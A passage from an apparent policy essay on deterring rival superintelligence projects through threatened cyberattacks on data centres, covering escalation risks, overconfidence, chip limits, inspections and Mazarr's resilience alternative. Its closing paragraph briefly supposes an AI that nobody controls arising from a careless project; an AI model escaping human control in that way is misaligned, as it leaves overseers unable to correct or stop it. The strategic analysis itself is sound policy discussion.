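In all these calculations, *p* is the rival's own estimate of the odds. Karl Mueller, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), emphasises that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. A state whose capability has expired can still deter a rival that doesn't know this. Gartzke and Lindsay add that vague threats help weak states by making them hard to tell from strong ones. But the rival may then take all such threats less seriously, including those from states that can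 carry them out.

### Early attacks, overconfidence and escalation

Unreliability makes deterrence more dangerous as well as weaker. A state that doubts its capability will last has a reason to attack before the threshold, and poor intelligence strengthens that reason. Arnold describes how fear can escalate when each side suspects that the other will attack if it believes superintelligence is near, so each considers attacking first. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues similarly warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

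Overconfidence can cause an attack that neither side expected. Suppose the rival would lose as much from a successful attack as it would gain from finishing its project, so that a 50% chance of success is enough to deter it. The threatening state thinks its attack has an 80% chance of success and expects the rival to stop. The rival thinks the chance is 20% and carries on. Each government has acted sensibly given its own estimate, but the threatening state now has to attack or abandon its threat. Gartzke and Lindsay explain many wars as the result of different expectations about who would win. Rivals can compare nuclear arsenals well enough to reduce such differences, but they can't inspect each other's hacking tools.

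Players in the wargame that Schneider and colleagues ran tended towards both errors. Vulnerable teams were also drawn to automating their response or delegating it to commanders in advance. A state with only days to act at an AI threshold might be tempted to do the same. That would save decision time, but the state could then attack because of a false alarm that no leader had examined.

The failure of a cyberattack could be more dangerous than the attack itself. If a state had announced a threshold, seen its rival cross it and failed to stop the project, it would have to back down or use force. In the earlier illustration, one capability failed 61% of the time. If the state then bombed the data centre in half of those cases, about 30% of crossings would lead to a physical strike, and attacks that worked but caused too short a delay could add to that figure. By then the rival would probably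 have noticed the failed cyberattack and might be expecting a strike.

Such a government might also attack the same company again by other electronic means. But the rival would now be searching its network, and each further attempt would leave less time before the rival reached superintelligence, making force seem more urgent.

### Ways to make the threat less dependent on one cyberattack

The easiest remedy is to threaten consequences without naming the means. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an essay by MAIM's inventors in TIME, mentions cyberattacks on data centres but describes no particular attack. A general threat gives the rival little to patch and leaves the state free to use whatever still works. But it also gives the rival little reason to believe that anything still works, unless the state is already known for such operations.

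A state would be more likely to succeed if it had several independent ways to carry out its threat, especially if some of them weren't cyberattacks. Blocking the rival's supply of chips would not stop a project that already had enough of them, but the state wouldn't have to keep its method secret, and the rival couldn't remove the threat by patching its software.

Physical force is the most reliable backstop, because a data centre can't move and missiles don't depend on its software. It also does the rival more damage. In the basic case, raising *C* from 1 to 3 lowers the chance of success needed for deterrence from 50% to 25%. But the rival has to believe that the state would use force. If it thought there was only a 20% chance of this extra damage, the required chance of success would fall only to 42%. A nuclear-armed rival has good reason to doubt that anyone would bomb its territory to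 stop a research project. Delaney suggests building data centres far from cities and military sites, so that strikes would kill fewer people. This would make the threat more believable, partly because carrying it out would be less terrible.

If states agreed to inspections, inspectors could notice a crossing sooner than spies. They could also reassure the rival that others weren't secretly racing ahead, which lowers *F*. Hendrycks and Khoja list AI-assisted inspections of data centres and methods of verifying where chips are. States could go further and require limits in the chips themselves, such as making a chip stop working unless its owner regularly renewed a permit. Both sides could know how the mechanism worked and test it before a crisis, which they can't do with a secret exploit. However, the limits would cover only new chips, engineers might find a way around them, and whoever issued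 the permits would have great power over other countries' AI industries.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that traditional arms control can work for AI, because military and civilian uses are so hard to tell apart that inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example by requiring distinct hardware. This would help less with MAIM's main concern, since a private company could start an intelligence recursion on civilian chips.

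Abecassis prefers redlines much earlier in development, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Outsiders can see factories and large buildings more easily than automated research. The state would also have more time to repair a failed capability, and more chances to try again. But both countries would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI, and the rival might find this much harder to accept than a ban on fully automated research.

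Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would abandon the threat. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects and take steps to make the promises believable. Each would watch the other closely and keep investing in AI to avoid falling far behind. Above all, they would make their societies and AI industries harder to cripple by dispersing, hardening and duplicating important systems. This is nearly the opposite of MAIM's advice against hardening. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a related RAND proposal, also relies on resilience, along with ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons.

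Mazarr argues that MAIM misreads the Cold War, because nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM would have both sides constantly preparing to strike first. His strategy doesn't depend on keeping an exploit secret, having a password that still works, or detecting within days that a rival has crossed a line.

Mazarr's argument depends on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, in which case no single advance would give one country power over all the others. He accepts that leaders might act differently if they came to believe in a sudden threshold. Promises of restraint could then break down quickly, and the two sides would not have agreed on limits or practised enforcing them.

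Resilience also protects a country better against a rival's AI than against an AI that nobody controls. Mazarr's plan includes work on alignment and control, but a state can do that work only on its own systems. If a rival's project were careless, a state that had followed his advice could warn the rival and share safety research, but it would have prepared no way to stop the project.
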